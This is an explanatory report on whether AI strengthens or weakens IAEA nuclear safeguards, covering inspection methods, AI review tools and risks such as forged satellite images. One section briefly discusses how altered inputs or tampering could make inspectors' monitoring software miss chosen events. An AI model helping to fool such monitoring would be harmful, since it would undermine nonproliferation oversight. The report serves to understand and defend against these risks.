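# Does AI Weaken or Strengthen IAEA Nuclear Safeguards?

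## How IAEA safeguards detect diversion and secret nuclear work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The inspections, measurements and analysis it uses for these checks are called safeguards. Most of this work supports the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Whether artificial intelligence (AI) strengthens or weakens safeguards depends a good deal on what evidence inspectors examine and who supplies it.

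### What states agree to

Each state signs its own safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The IAEA says it applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, 182 of which had comprehensive agreements covering all nuclear material in all peaceful activities. India, Israel and Pakistan, which are not in the NPT, have agreements that cover only specified material, equipment and facilities. The five nuclear-weapon states volunteer a list of civilian facilities, and the IAEA chooses from it. The IAEA draws narrower conclusions where agreements cover less. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that, for those five states, the IAEA vouches only for material in the facilities it selected.

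Under a comprehensive agreement, the state declares its nuclear material and facilities, and the IAEA checks that the declaration is correct and complete. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) sets three aims for such states. Inspectors look for diversion, which is the unreported removal of declared material from peaceful use, and for unreported production or processing at declared sites. They also look for undeclared activity, meaning nuclear material or work anywhere in the country that the state was obliged to report but did not.

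The IAEA cannot inspect wherever it likes. A state can reject an individual inspector. During routine inspections, inspectors can access only agreed points in a facility and its accounting records. The IAEA must normally give at least 24 hours' notice where there is plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere, though some inspections may be unannounced. Inspections of a reactor are usually limited to 50 inspector-days a year. The IAEA can seek a special inspection if it wants to see more, but it must consult the state first, and it needs the state's agreement to visit additional places.

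A state that refuses an inspection takes a political risk, because the governments on the IAEA's Board of Governors can find it in non-compliance. But they do not always insist on access. After Israel bombed a secret, nearly finished reactor in Syria in 2007, Syria allowed inspectors one visit and refused any more. The IAEA never called for a special inspection, according to an analysis of safeguards from Harvard's Belfer Center.

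### Confirming declared material

The first of the IAEA's two main tasks starts with bookkeeping. Operators keep records, the state sends reports based on them, and inspectors compare both with what they count, weigh and measure. In a plant that handles powders or liquids, the opening stock plus receipts minus shipments should equal the closing stock. The two figures almost never match exactly, because every measurement has some error. The IAEA therefore tests whether the gap is bigger than measurement error can explain, and it sets the test so that false alarms are rare (typically about 1%). In a very large plant, the measurement error itself may be large, which makes a real loss harder to detect.

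Inspectors leave equipment in place to monitor facilities between visits. Seals show whether anyone has opened a container. Cameras record movements, and in surveillance review an inspector checks the images for movements that do not match the state's declarations. Unattended radiation detectors count fuel as it leaves a reactor or passes through a gate. The equipment carries tamper indicators, and authentication measures assure the IAEA that the data came from the right instrument.

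How much material has to go missing before it matters? The IAEA works with the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the making of a bomb cannot be excluded. The figure allows for losses in manufacture, so it is larger than the amount that ends up in a device. Beside it stands the conversion time, an estimate of how long a state would need to turn the material into metal weapon components. The IAEA's current values are these:

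| Starting material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either | As for the metal | 1–3 weeks |
| Either, inside irradiated fuel | As for the metal | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

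Inspectors usually measure a random sample of items, large enough to give a chosen probability of detecting the loss of one significant quantity. The IAEA's basic formula for the sample size is *n* = *N*(1 − β^(1/*D*)), where *N* is the number of items in store, β the accepted chance of missing the loss, and *D* the smallest number of missing items that would add up to one significant quantity.

Suppose a pond holds 200 spent fuel assemblies with 4 kg of plutonium in each. Two missing assemblies make 8 kg, so *D* is 2. For a 90% chance of picking at least one of the two gaps, inspectors must check 137 assemblies, more than twice the 59 needed for a 50% chance. A 20% chance requires only 22. The IAEA uses all three levels. The real detection probability can be lower than the chosen one because the instrument may not detect the fault in an item that inspectors check.

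Detection must come early enough to be useful, so the IAEA uses conversion times to guide how often it checks. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) gives one month as the goal for detecting the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium. That is longer than the conversion times for highly enriched uranium metal and its pure compounds. Those times rest on the strong assumption that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, but the margin is still thin. The Belfer Center calls timely detection "very difficult, if not impossible" where separated plutonium or centrifuge enrichment is involved. Safeguards can still make a state fear that a diversion will be detected.

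### One shipment, start to finish

A hypothetical shipment shows how safeguards measures work together. A reactor operator wants to move twelve spent fuel assemblies in one shielded cask to a central storage pond elsewhere in the country.

The process begins with a declaration in which the operator, through the national authority, tells the IAEA the date, the cask number, the identity of each assembly and the amount of plutonium it calculates to be inside. All of this information comes from the state, and the IAEA has not yet verified it.

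The IAEA's own camera records activity at the reactor pond. An inspector reviews the images to check that a cask entered the water on the declared morning and left that evening, and to look for any undeclared cask. A radiation monitor at the gateway can confirm that irradiated fuel went through. The IAEA collects this evidence itself, although an inspector can tell little about a closed cask's contents from a picture.

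Before the cask leaves, an inspector closes it with an IAEA seal, though some states let the operator apply an electronic one. At the destination, an inspector checks the seal's identity and looks for signs of tampering. An intact seal is good evidence that nobody opened the cask on the way. The IAEA would like to track such casks securely without sending anyone along. Its *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists this among 17 capabilities with the highest priority for outside support.

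At the storage pond, staff unload the fuel under water and inspectors measure a sample of the assemblies. One instrument, the Passive Gamma Emission Tomographic system, makes an image from the radiation an assembly gives off and can detect a single missing fuel pin. The image is independent evidence, but the figure for the fuel's plutonium content is less so because it usually still depends on the operator's account of how long the fuel spent in the reactor.

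In Vienna, analysts match the sender's report with the receiver's, and check both against the images, the seal record and the measurements. The result goes into the state evaluation, the IAEA's continuing comparison of everything it knows about a state's nuclear programme. The IAEA bases its conclusions on this evaluation, which also considers undeclared activity. One route to a bomb in the IAEA's glossary starts with the diversion of declared spent fuel, continues with undeclared reprocessing at a declared plant, and ends with the making of plutonium metal at an undeclared site. Cameras and seals guard the start of that route, but there are none at the undeclared site.

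### Finding what a state has not declared

Until 1991 the IAEA assumed that any secret programme would have links to the declared one, so monitoring declared material would expose it. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, an extensive secret weapons programme came to light there. The Belfer Center explains that inspections had missed it because it had no obvious links to declared activities. A state can therefore account for all its declared material while working on weapons at an undeclared site.

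The IAEA responded in 1993 with a reform programme to check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. Existing agreements allowed some of the measures, but others needed new legal authority. In 1997 the Board of Governors approved the model for the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives the IAEA more information and wider access than a standard safeguards agreement. For example, a state with a protocol reports on its uranium mines, which standard agreements leave out. Inspectors may also visit places beyond the agreed points to check that a nuclear site holds no undeclared material or to settle a question about what the state has reported. The state can ask for "managed access" to protect commercial secrets or sensitive weapons-related know-how, as long as the IAEA can still carry out its checks.

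The protocol expanded the IAEA's tools more than its mandate. The IAEA holds that a comprehensive agreement always covered all the material a state was obliged to place under safeguards, whether or not the state declared it. In *IAEA Safeguards*, a study for Sweden's radiation safety regulator, Rockwood, Mayhew and colleagues (2019) describe renewed challenges to the agency's right and duty to verify that states' declarations are complete, and to its use of special inspections. They regard the IAEA's authority as settled and urge its staff and member states to rebut baseless objections.

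By mid-2025, according to the IAEA, 138 states had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. The IAEA can draw its "broader conclusion", that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful activities, only for these states. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c): Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026) notes that the IAEA has drawn this conclusion for 75 states and is still evaluating 63 others. The conclusion rests on finding no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, so its value depends on how likely the IAEA is to detect such activity when it occurs.

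Five main kinds of evidence could supply one.

- **Environmental sampling.** Inspectors collect dust and other traces whose composition can reveal past nuclear work. They usually wipe surfaces with ultraclean cloth, and laboratories examine particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The team first swipes its own hands and clothes, since a speck carried in from elsewhere could give a false result. The Additional Protocol also foresees sampling over wide areas, but only once the Board of Governors has approved the method.
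- **Satellite images.** They can show construction, traffic or demolition at places inspectors have never visited. They do not show what happens under a roof.
- **Publications.** Scientific papers, news reports and company material can point to skills or projects missing from a declaration.
- **Trade data.** Exports of specialised equipment may point to a plant that the buyer has not declared. Since 1993 states have been able to report such trade to the IAEA voluntarily.
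- **Information from other states.** This includes intelligence that the IAEA has no means of collecting itself.

Open-source information consists of publications, commercial satellite images and public trade records. Most of it, like the intelligence, comes from people the IAEA does not control, unlike images from a sealed camera or a swipe sample taken by an inspector.

Past cases suggest that detection depends heavily on these outside leads. In the 1990s, information suggested that Iran had obtained undeclared material, but nothing pointed to a particular site until 2002. Inspectors then uncovered a complicated secret programme over several years. Libya agreed to give up its programme in secret talks with the United States and Britain, which then passed intelligence to the IAEA. In North Korea, by contrast, it emerged soon after inspections began that the state had left earlier nuclear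 work out of its declaration.

Russia and some other states have objected that the IAEA lacks reliable protection against false or forged information. The Belfer Center replies that information only helps the agency decide where to look, and that a claim about a particular place is easy to test by inspection. That answer works well when the state lets inspectors in, but less well when a forged document names no place or when inspectors have lost access, as at several sites in Iran since 2025.

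### The volume of evidence

The IAEA held a safeguards symposium in Vienna in November 2026. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the agency's 2025 workload, taken from a video shown at the opening: nearly 3,000 in-field verifications across 191 states, nearly 1,000 samples, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras to maintain, more than 2,800 commercial satellite images and more than 24,000 seals to verify. That works out to about 66 seals a day and an average of about 15 satellite images per state for the whole year. Fifteen images is not many for finding an unknown building, even if the IAEA concentrates them on the places that worry it most.

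Money is also short. The Belfer Center put the annual safeguards budget at little more than 3% of what New York City spends on its police, and said that routine inspections leave limited effort for searching for secret programmes. The IAEA expects a growing workload and strained budgets.

Much of this work consists of people looking through images, records and documents for the few that do not fit. The questions for this report are whether AI can help them read this evidence and whether it can help a state falsify it.

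## AI tools that inspectors use or are testing

Most AI tools built for safeguards sort large amounts of evidence so that a person has to look closely at only a small part of it. Some are already in use, while others have run only on simulated plants.

| Task | What goes in | What the model does | What a person decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance review | Camera images from a facility | Picks out periods of possible relevant activity | Whether the movements match the declaration | Euratom is rolling out a tool; the IAEA reports some use |
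| Satellite change detection | Images of one place from different dates | Marks what has altered | Whether the change matters | In development at the IAEA in 2024 |
| Open-source ranking | Papers, news and web pages | Scores relevance and sorts by subject | What to keep and what it means | IAEA prototype, then reported benefits in 2025 |
| Trade analysis | Records of sales and shipments | Flags unusual purchases | Whether to look into the buyer | IAEA tests in the early 2020s |
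| Particle comparison | Measurements of particles from samples | Finds similar particles in a database | What a match says about past work | In development at the IAEA in 2024 |
| Diversion detection | Sensor readings, mostly simulated | Flags departures from normal operation | Whether material is missing | Research |

### Surveillance review

Inspectors from Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, apply safeguards in the EU alongside IAEA inspectors. In Luxembourg, they check video footage from nuclear installations across the EU. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's scientific service, has built them an AI tool called the "next generation model trainer". The JRC's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) reports that the tool can cut the number of events for focused manual review in a six-month period from 700 to 11.

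Inspectors train the tool themselves. They start with limited data, which makes the first training quick, and then test and validate the model at length with the JRC's scientists. The trained model marks periods when something relevant may have happened. An inspector still compares those periods with the declaration, so the tool only has to detect that a cask moved. Inspectors can train it to do this on ordinary declared movements, without examples of diversion.

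The rollout serves Euratom's inspectors, not the IAEA's. The IAEA says machine learning has already helped to analyse surveillance recordings, verify spent fuel and find outliers in large datasets, and it sees room for further use. Its *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), the report of a January 2025 workshop with 30 outside experts, suggests exploring models that handle both images and text as a way to detect unexpected movements of nuclear material.

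The JRC says its tool still spots everything that matters, but it published no miss rate with the figures. The drop from 700 events to 11 measures only the work saved, which would be the same if the tool had picked 11 events at random.

Confirming that a tool has a low miss rate takes many test events. If a tool flags all 11 events that testers know to be relevant, the upper limit on its true miss rate is still about 24% at 95% confidence. A tool that misses 24% of relevant events would have about a 5% chance of flagging all 11 (0.76^11 ≈ 0.05). A perfect score on 59 events would lower the limit to 5%, and a perfect score on about 300 would lower it to 1%. At 11 relevant events every six months, collecting 300 would take almost 14 years. Old footage from many sites, which inspectors have already reviewed by eye, could supply them much sooner.

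Spot checks of the discarded events provide less assurance than they seem to. Suppose inspectors re-examine a random 100 of the 689 discarded events and find nothing relevant. At 95% confidence, the other 589 could still include up to 18 relevant events, more than the tool flagged.

People also miss things, especially after hours of footage in which nothing happens. A fair test would give inspectors and the tool the same footage, with staged movements added, and count what each misses. Some of the staged movements would have to be unusual, because somebody diverting fuel might avoid the usual cask, route and hour. Testing a tool on three hundred routine cask transfers shows only how well it detects routine ones.

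### Satellite images

Change-detection software compares two images pixel by pixel or object by object and marks the differences. An analyst then decides whether a change, such as a new roof or cleared ground, is relevant and fits what the state has told the IAEA about the site. Schneeweiss, Stojadinovic and Baude (2024), who all work at the IAEA, list change detection among the methods that the agency's information division was developing in *The IAEA's Innovative Approach to Address the Challenges in the Collection*.

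The IAEA bought 556 satellite images in 2017 and 1,768 in 2023, according to *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024), a workshop report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. The report describes help with satellite images as one of the two most achievable near-term uses of AI in safeguards. The main obstacle is a shortage of labelled images, in which experts have marked the relevant objects so that a model can learn which changes matter. Labelling is slow, few images show real weapons work, and governments may consider those images too sensitive to share. Shadows, snow and crops also differ from one image to the next, so a poorly trained model can flag too many innocent changes for an analyst to check. The report recommends that the IAEA develop its own benchmarks for satellite imagery and test models under safeguards conditions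 before relying on them.

Change detection needs an earlier image of the right place, so it suits monitoring known sites, which the IAEA already watches, better than searching for a secret plant at an unknown location. If software reduces the time needed to review each image, analysts could examine more territory, but the IAEA would still have to obtain the images. In its priorities for 2026, the IAEA gives top rank to using more radar, thermal and other sensor data from space, which will give analysts more to review.

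### Ranking open-source documents

The IAEA's Open-Source Information System (OSIS) continuously collects public documents from the web for analysts to review, tag and annotate. The items they keep go into a library that supports the state evaluation. Parada and colleagues describe an IAEA prototype that added two models to OSIS. One ranks new documents by predicted relevance, and the other sorts them by the part of the nuclear fuel cycle they concern, such as enrichment or reprocessing. By January 2025 the IAEA was reporting gains from AI in finding and prioritising open-source information, so at least some of this work had gone beyond the prototype.

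Machine learning is better suited to document ranking than to most safeguards tasks, because analysts produce labelled examples every day by tagging documents. But the model learns what analysts found relevant in the past. A state's new line of research may not resemble any of it, so the model may rank documents about that research low, and analysts may never read them.

Ordinary keyword search has a similar weakness because it finds only documents that contain the analyst's terms. Software that measures similarity of content could find papers that describe the same work in different words. Based on the IAEA's prototype work, Parada and colleagues say such software could help spot new research topics and match research that collaborating states have in common.

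Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could also summarise the library and answer questions about it, but they sometimes give plausible answers that are wrong. Retrieval-augmented generation partly addresses this by first finding relevant passages in the library and giving them to the model along with the question. The analyst can check the answer against those passages, and staff can update the library without retraining the model. The system can still miss an important passage. For search and classification, the workshop report suggests considering smaller, more transparent models. Language models have improved a great deal since January 2025, but an analyst who has to defend a finding will still want to see its source.

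### Trade records

A secret enrichment or reprocessing plant needs specialised equipment, some of which may have to come from abroad. A model could search sales and shipping records for purchases that do not fit the buyer's known business, and an analyst would then investigate the buyer. *Establishing Ethical Guidelines for Applying Artificial Intelligence to IAEA Safeguards*, Murphy and Barr's paper on a September 2022 workshop, reports that the IAEA was "identifying, evaluating, and testing" AI-based or automated tools for trade analysis, among other tasks. In January 2026 the IAEA listed awareness of nuclear trade among the capabilities it needs outside support for. The entry does not mention AI and is not one of the 17 top priorities.

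False alarms are a severe problem here because the events sought are rare. In an invented example, 100,000 trade records include 10 purchases for a secret programme. A tool flags 9 of the 10 but also wrongly flags 1% of the innocent records, or about 1,000, so only one alert in 112 is real. If each alert takes two hours to check, an analyst needs more than a working year for all of them. For half of the alerts to be real, the tool could wrongly flag only about one innocent record in 11,000.

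A second kind of evidence can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose satellite images show unexplained construction at the sites of 90% of the illicit buyers and 1% of the innocent ones. Analysts who follow up only the buyers with both signs would have about 8 real cases and 10 false alarms, but would miss one more real case. These figures hold only if the two signs are independent among innocent buyers, and they may well not be, because a legitimate company that is expanding fast will order unusual equipment and put up new buildings at the same time.

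A tool that searches trade records is more useful for deciding where to look than for accusing anyone. Even for that, the IAEA needs good records. Reporting exports is voluntary for some states, and a buyer that uses a front company may not appear under its own name.

### Particles and measurements

Environmental sampling gives AI more reliable data, because inspectors collect the samples themselves. Schneeweiss and colleagues report that the IAEA is developing software to compare particles measured in laboratories with those in a global database of earlier samples. A close match might mean that someone ran a particular process at the site, or that equipment arrived from another country with the particles already on it. An analyst still has to work out which explanation is right. The IAEA also wants to get better at recognising man-made particles under an electron microscope from their shape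 and chemical elements.

Declared plants leave particles behind, so developers of such tools have real examples of enrichment and other nuclear work, but almost no real examples of diversion.

Machine learning could also improve the instruments. Inspectors measure uranium enrichment by recording the gamma rays it emits. *Data-driven optimization of pixelated CdZnTe spectrometers for uranium enrichment assay* (2025), a study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, is about a data-driven way to tune one type of gamma-ray detector for this job. The US government's international safeguards office funded the work. Testers can check any improvement by measuring uranium of known enrichment. Smaller measurement errors would make false declarations easier to detect.

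### Diversion in simulated plants

Developers of AI tools have few examples of diversion because states have rarely been caught taking declared material, and the best-known secret programmes, such as Iraq's, were largely separate from it. Plant data are also confidential, so even a good example might never reach developers. Facilities differ too, so a loss may leave different traces at different plants, and a model trained on the few known cases could easily fail on the next one.

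Developers have two ways around this. They can train a model on data from normal operation, so that it flags any reading that deviates from the normal pattern. They can also simulate a plant, remove material from the simulation and test whether the model detects the loss. Many projects combine the two.

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States has used a virtual plant to work on automatically detecting diversion at reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from spent fuel (PNNL, 2022). *Enhancing Nuclear Safeguards with Time Series Sketching-Based Nuclear Material Loss Tracking* describes a method for finding losses in streams of sensor data. The method is meant for a "digital twin", a computer model that runs alongside a real plant. At an enrichment plant, a model could combine signals that inspectors usually consider separately. For example, scales that weigh uranium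 cylinders help to show whether declared material is missing, but they could also help to reveal undeclared production.

In November 2026, Green Savers' *Inteligência artificial poderá ajudar inspetores da ONU a detetar enriquecimento de urânio* reported that researchers at the University of Sharjah in the United Arab Emirates had developed an AI system that could strengthen the monitoring of nuclear material. The IAEA is still looking for a way to detect in real time when plants that have declared only low enrichment produce highly enriched uranium.

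Good performance on a simulated plant is weak evidence that a model will work at a real one. In real plants, sensors drift, operators change their routines and material settles in pipes, and a model trained only on clean simulated data may raise false alarms in response. The simulations also include only the kinds of theft that the researchers thought of. Trials at working plants could measure the false alarm rate fairly quickly, but measuring how often the model misses a theft would require staging thefts, which an operator may be reluctant to allow.

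Simulation has a second use that avoids some of these problems. Schneeweiss and colleagues report that the IAEA uses AI models to produce realistic accounting and inspection data. With these data, outside experts can develop statistical methods and staff can train without seeing any state's confidential records.

### What the IAEA allows, and what holds it back

The IAEA's workshop report says that AI "cannot replace IAEA analysts and inspectors nor recommend safeguards conclusions". Analysts may use a model to help choose which clips to watch, but not to suggest whether a state is meeting its safeguards commitments. The IAEA intended the report, a summary of expert discussions, to inform its future internal AI policies. The report recommends starting small, keeping people in control, checking outputs throughout a tool's life and using simple models for well-defined tasks.

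In January 2026 the IAEA turned this interest into a programme. An initiative called "SGAi" will identify uses for AI and deploy it, mainly to make safeguards more efficient, under policies for responsible use. A second project, "SGLake", will combine data from many sources on one secure platform with rules for managing them. SGLake may matter more at first, since a model cannot compare a satellite image with a state's declaration if they are stored in separate systems. The 17 top priorities also include tools for advanced analysis, including AI, and better AI knowledge among staff. The IAEA's *Scientific Programme* for its November 2026 symposium listed the deployment of AI and the oversight and upkeep of AI tools as separate topics.

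The IAEA keeps sensitive information on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet, so analysts there cannot send documents to a commercial chatbot. They need models that run on the IAEA's own computers, and in 2026 the agency was still seeking a better way to process documents in many languages inside that network. Smaller models make it easier to use AI under these restrictions, as do tools that run on a portable device. *Machine learning at the edge to improve in-field safeguards inspections* (2024) describes one such tool, an assistant for inspectors that Sandia National Laboratories in the United States spent two and a half years developing.

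Confidentiality also limits who can train a model and what data they can use. Euratom's tool shows that inspectors and scientists can train one inside a secure environment, at least on video. The IAEA would have to do the same for facilities in many more countries, some of which may not want their footage used for training.

Tight budgets give the IAEA a reason to adopt AI but also make it harder to do so. The regular budget pays for inspections, while new capabilities increasingly depend on voluntary contributions from states and other partners. A donor might pay to build a tool, but someone also has to pay to retest it whenever a facility installs a new crane or moves a camera.

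The objection that AI outputs are hard to explain is more serious for some outputs than for others. At the 2022 workshop that Murphy and Barr describe, 15 American specialists discussed a hypothetical AI system that searches for signs of undeclared work. They thought that monitoring the system for bias and keeping people in charge of it would help the IAEA answer states that complained of discrimination. The objection is easier to answer when a model flags a video clip or document, because an inspector can watch or read it and base the finding on that evidence, regardless of why the model flagged it.

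When the tool shows an inspector 11 events out of 700, nobody looks at the other 689, so the software in practice decides on those, even if a person signs the conclusion. Inspectors could keep some control by adding staged events to the footage and reviewing a random sample of the discarded events every time. One round of these checks would prove little, but results from many sites over several years could be combined to measure how often the tool discards events it should have kept. The checks would take up some of the hours that the tool saves.

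## What is known about AI as an aid to concealment

No state is publicly known to have used AI to deceive the IAEA. This is only mildly reassuring, since a state that succeeded would keep it secret. The case for concern rests on incidents outside safeguards, experiments on other systems, official warnings and conjecture. The claim that AI helps states cheat may mean any of four things, and the evidence for them varies considerably.

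| Claim | Strongest public evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| AI forges open-source information or floods it with fakes | Fake satellite images in recent conflicts | Incidents outside safeguards; official warnings about safeguards |
| Errors or tampering mislead inspectors' own software | Altered pictures have fooled other image-recognition models | Experiments on other systems; official warnings |
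| AI lets a secret programme be smaller or need fewer experts | The IAEA names AI as a technology that could help proliferation | Official warnings; the size of the effect is conjecture |
| AI helps an accused state discredit true findings | A rumour that an algorithm produced the IAEA's findings on Iran | Incident, though it involved no forgery |

### Forged images and false leads

In March 2026, during the conflict in the Middle East, a viral post claimed that painted aircraft silhouettes were serving as decoys for enemy fire. *Spotting Fake Satellite Imagery* (2026), a guide from the mapping company Soar Atlas, identifies the post's picture as AI-generated. The guide's warning signs include the lack of a named satellite operator and more detail than commercial satellites usually capture. The Hebrew article *לא רק טילים ומטוסים* (Wullman, 2026) lists AI-manipulated satellite images, dummy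 targets and psychological campaigns among the deceptions of the war between Iran, Israel and the United States.

Making such pictures takes little skill. On 30 July 2026 Google Earth introduced an experimental feature that added whatever a user typed to a satellite view of a real place. Within hours researchers had produced fake bomb craters and nuclear power plants. Matt Korda placed a fake Russian missile silo next to a real one (*Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery*, Federation of American Scientists, 2026). Google said anyone in doubt could check an image for its digital watermark, but Korda wrote that researchers quickly disproved this and that casual viewers would not bother to check. *Google adds AI to satellite images, raising fears of deepfakes* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported similar alarm among journalists, human rights advocates and open-source analysts. Google withdrew the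 feature a day later, for the time being.

These informal experiments show that one person can produce a plausible fake satellite image of a nuclear site in minutes. An IAEA analyst might not accept the image, because the analyst can compare it with an original from the satellite company.

In 2024 Parada and colleagues wrote that states could use AI to forge satellite images, to hide their own illicit activities or to implicate another state, but they cited no case of either. In their one example of altered imagery, a Swedish state agency hid a government headquarters on aerial photographs by superimposing trees and fields, without using AI. The summary of the IAEA's January 2025 workshop warns that generative AI "enables disinformation at an unprecedented scale". To combat this, it suggests specially trained models, fact-checking tools, regulation and better knowledge of AI.

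Fake documents may be easier to plant than fake satellite images, and forgers were planting them long before generative AI. In 2003 the IAEA found that papers describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forged. Parada and colleagues, quoting a memoir by the agency's former head Mohamed ElBaradei, describe checks on outside information that range from comparison with safeguards data to "google searches and common sense". These checks work best on careless forgeries, and AI may help forgers make fewer mistakes.

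A false lead can do harm even if it is soon exposed, because somebody has to check it. In Bloomberg's *Peter Thiel in Eye of Iran Storm as Deadline Looms for Trump* (2018), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group warned that even a little false information in the 55,000 files Israel said it had taken from Tehran could set off a flurry of unnecessary snap inspections.

Suppose a team can check 100 leads a year and receives exactly 100, of which 5 are real. If someone adds 400 convincing fakes, the team can check only a fifth of the leads and will find one real case on average. AI makes fakes easier to produce, but it could also help the team separate them from real leads. The outcome depends on whether AI improves faster at producing fakes or at detecting them.

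### Errors and tampering in the inspectors' software

Software can mislead inspectors even when no adversary is involved. The IAEA's workshop summary treats wrong answers from language models as inevitable at the time and urges the agency to look for ways to detect them.

Tampering is more worrying than ordinary error because the state would choose which event the tool misses. A tool might miss 1% of cask movements in a test without tampering. If a state found a way to make the tool miss one particular movement, the 1% figure would not indicate the chance of detecting that movement.

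For more than a decade, computer scientists have shown that image-recognition models can misread deliberately altered pictures, even when people notice nothing odd. Those experiments apply only partly to safeguards, because a sealed camera that authenticates its data gives an outsider much less opportunity to alter a picture than a website does. A proper robustness test would run the safeguards tool itself on footage from the kind of facility it monitors and measure how much its miss rate rises when somebody is trying to mislead it. The testers would have good reason to keep detailed results confidential, so outsiders may never learn how well a tool did.

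False data can also mislead a sound model. In the Bloomberg article, Andreas Persbo, then head of the verification group Vertic, warned that if false assumptions enter an analysis system without a suitable qualifier, "you'll end up convincing yourself that shadows are real."

Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities* describes an IAEA research project that will look for vulnerabilities in AI systems and ways to protect them from risks such as data manipulation. The project concerns AI in nuclear facilities and other nuclear applications, which is a wider subject than inspectors' tools.

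In its January 2026 priorities, the IAEA asked for help to quickly detect breaches of unattended monitoring equipment. It also wants to assess how vulnerable the equipment is, particularly to "threats arising from technology advancements". This entry in the list does not mention AI and is not one of the 17 top priorities. Elsewhere in the list, the agency proposes using AI to detect security problems in its information systems.

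### Smaller secret programmes

Experts often give away a secret programme by publishing, ordering equipment and talking. If AI could do some of their work, a state might need fewer experts and leave fewer traces.

The official warnings on this point are short. The IAEA's workshop summary notes that AI "may be used in nuclear material production", including enrichment and reprocessing, and calls on policymakers and industry to work together to prevent misuse. The January 2026 priorities include an objective to identify and reduce the risks from "proliferation enabling technologies", and give AI and 3D printing as examples. Neither document describes a case or estimates how much AI would help.

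The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, warns that AI opens "new pathways for evasion, falsification, and cyberattacks", and that combining AI with 3D printing could make counterfeit parts a worse problem. Printing can also bypass controls on nuclear technology, because digital designs are hard to detect and regulate. Its example is a pump part installed at a Slovenian reactor in 2017, which engineers had printed without the original drawings. But that was one replacement part for a declared civilian reactor, and equipping a secret plant would take far more.

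AI could plausibly help a state hide a nuclear programme, since much of the work is engineering and planning that AI might speed up, and the state might then need fewer experts. The size of the effect is guesswork, and a government that measured it would probably keep the result secret. Even with few experts, a secret plant would need nuclear material, a building and electricity, and its work could still leave particles for inspectors to find. The evidence most likely to be lost is from publications, trade records and human sources.

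### Doubt about true findings

If an accused state can persuade other governments that the IAEA is wrong, it does not have to fool the IAEA. In June 2025 the Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations. It was the first such finding against Iran in nearly two decades (Alvira, 2026, *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*). Only 19 of the Board's 35 members voted for the resolution, and most of the rest abstained. With a majority that thin, a state gains by making even a few governments unsure whether the IAEA is right.

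Iran could already attack the IAEA's findings without AI. Ynetnews' *Iran denies IAEA claims of undeclared nuclear activity, blames Israel for ‘sabotage’* reports that Iran dismissed an IAEA report on past activities at three sites as based on "fabricated Israeli intelligence". Iran also said that someone had planted the suspicious traces there.

Generative AI makes denials of this kind easier to believe, because people who have seen many fake images have more reason to doubt a real one. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes AI as a chance for every side in a war to "[t]rade documented reality for permanent doubt". Korda imagines an army that bombs a school and responds with a fake image of suspicious tunnels beneath it. A government could likewise use fake images to cast doubt on a real satellite image of a secret nuclear site.

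The clearest case involving the IAEA required only a rumour about AI. In June 2025 articles began to claim that an algorithm called Mosaic was behind the agency's findings on Iran. A version in TRANSCEND Media Service's *The Key Nuclear Allegation That Started the Iran-Israeli War* describes Mosaic as an AI platform from Palantir, an American data-analysis company, and claims that its data shaped the IAEA's report of 31 May. In PassBlue's opinion essay *Palantir, Seemingly Everywhere All at Once* (2025), a former IAEA legal officer repeated that Palantir had "apparently" played a role in an IAEA report on Iran. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2026) gives a different account, in which Mosaic flagged an apparent surge of enriched uranium between 6 and 12 June, too late to have shaped the May report.

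The story is partly true. The IAEA modernised its safeguards department's computer systems through a project called Mosaic. When the project finished, the IAEA (2018) put its cost at €41 million and described more than 20 applications that help staff plan inspections, process states' declarations and collect open-source information. Bloomberg reported the same year that Palantir's software was at Mosaic's "analytical core". The software mapped connections between people, places and material, and helped the agency plan and justify unscheduled inspections. None of this shows that an algorithm produced the 2025 findings.

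Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, answered the allegation at a press conference in New York in October 2025. According to Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025), an AI-written summary of the event, he denied that the agency blindly follows "some mysterious AI platform" and said that AI helps to filter and order information, while inspectors draw the conclusions. In UNifeed's *UN / IAEA GROSSI PRESSER* (2025), the UN's video record, he also rejected the charge that an IAEA report led to the war, saying the report contained "nothing fundamentally different" from what the agency had reported for many years.

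Grossi has an obvious interest in denying the allegation, but the IAEA's findings fit his account. The three sites had long been under investigation, and the dispute about them concerned physical traces. The report also described a sharp rise in Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60%, which inspectors had been measuring at declared plants. Software could have helped organise this evidence, but the case against Iran did not depend on a prediction.

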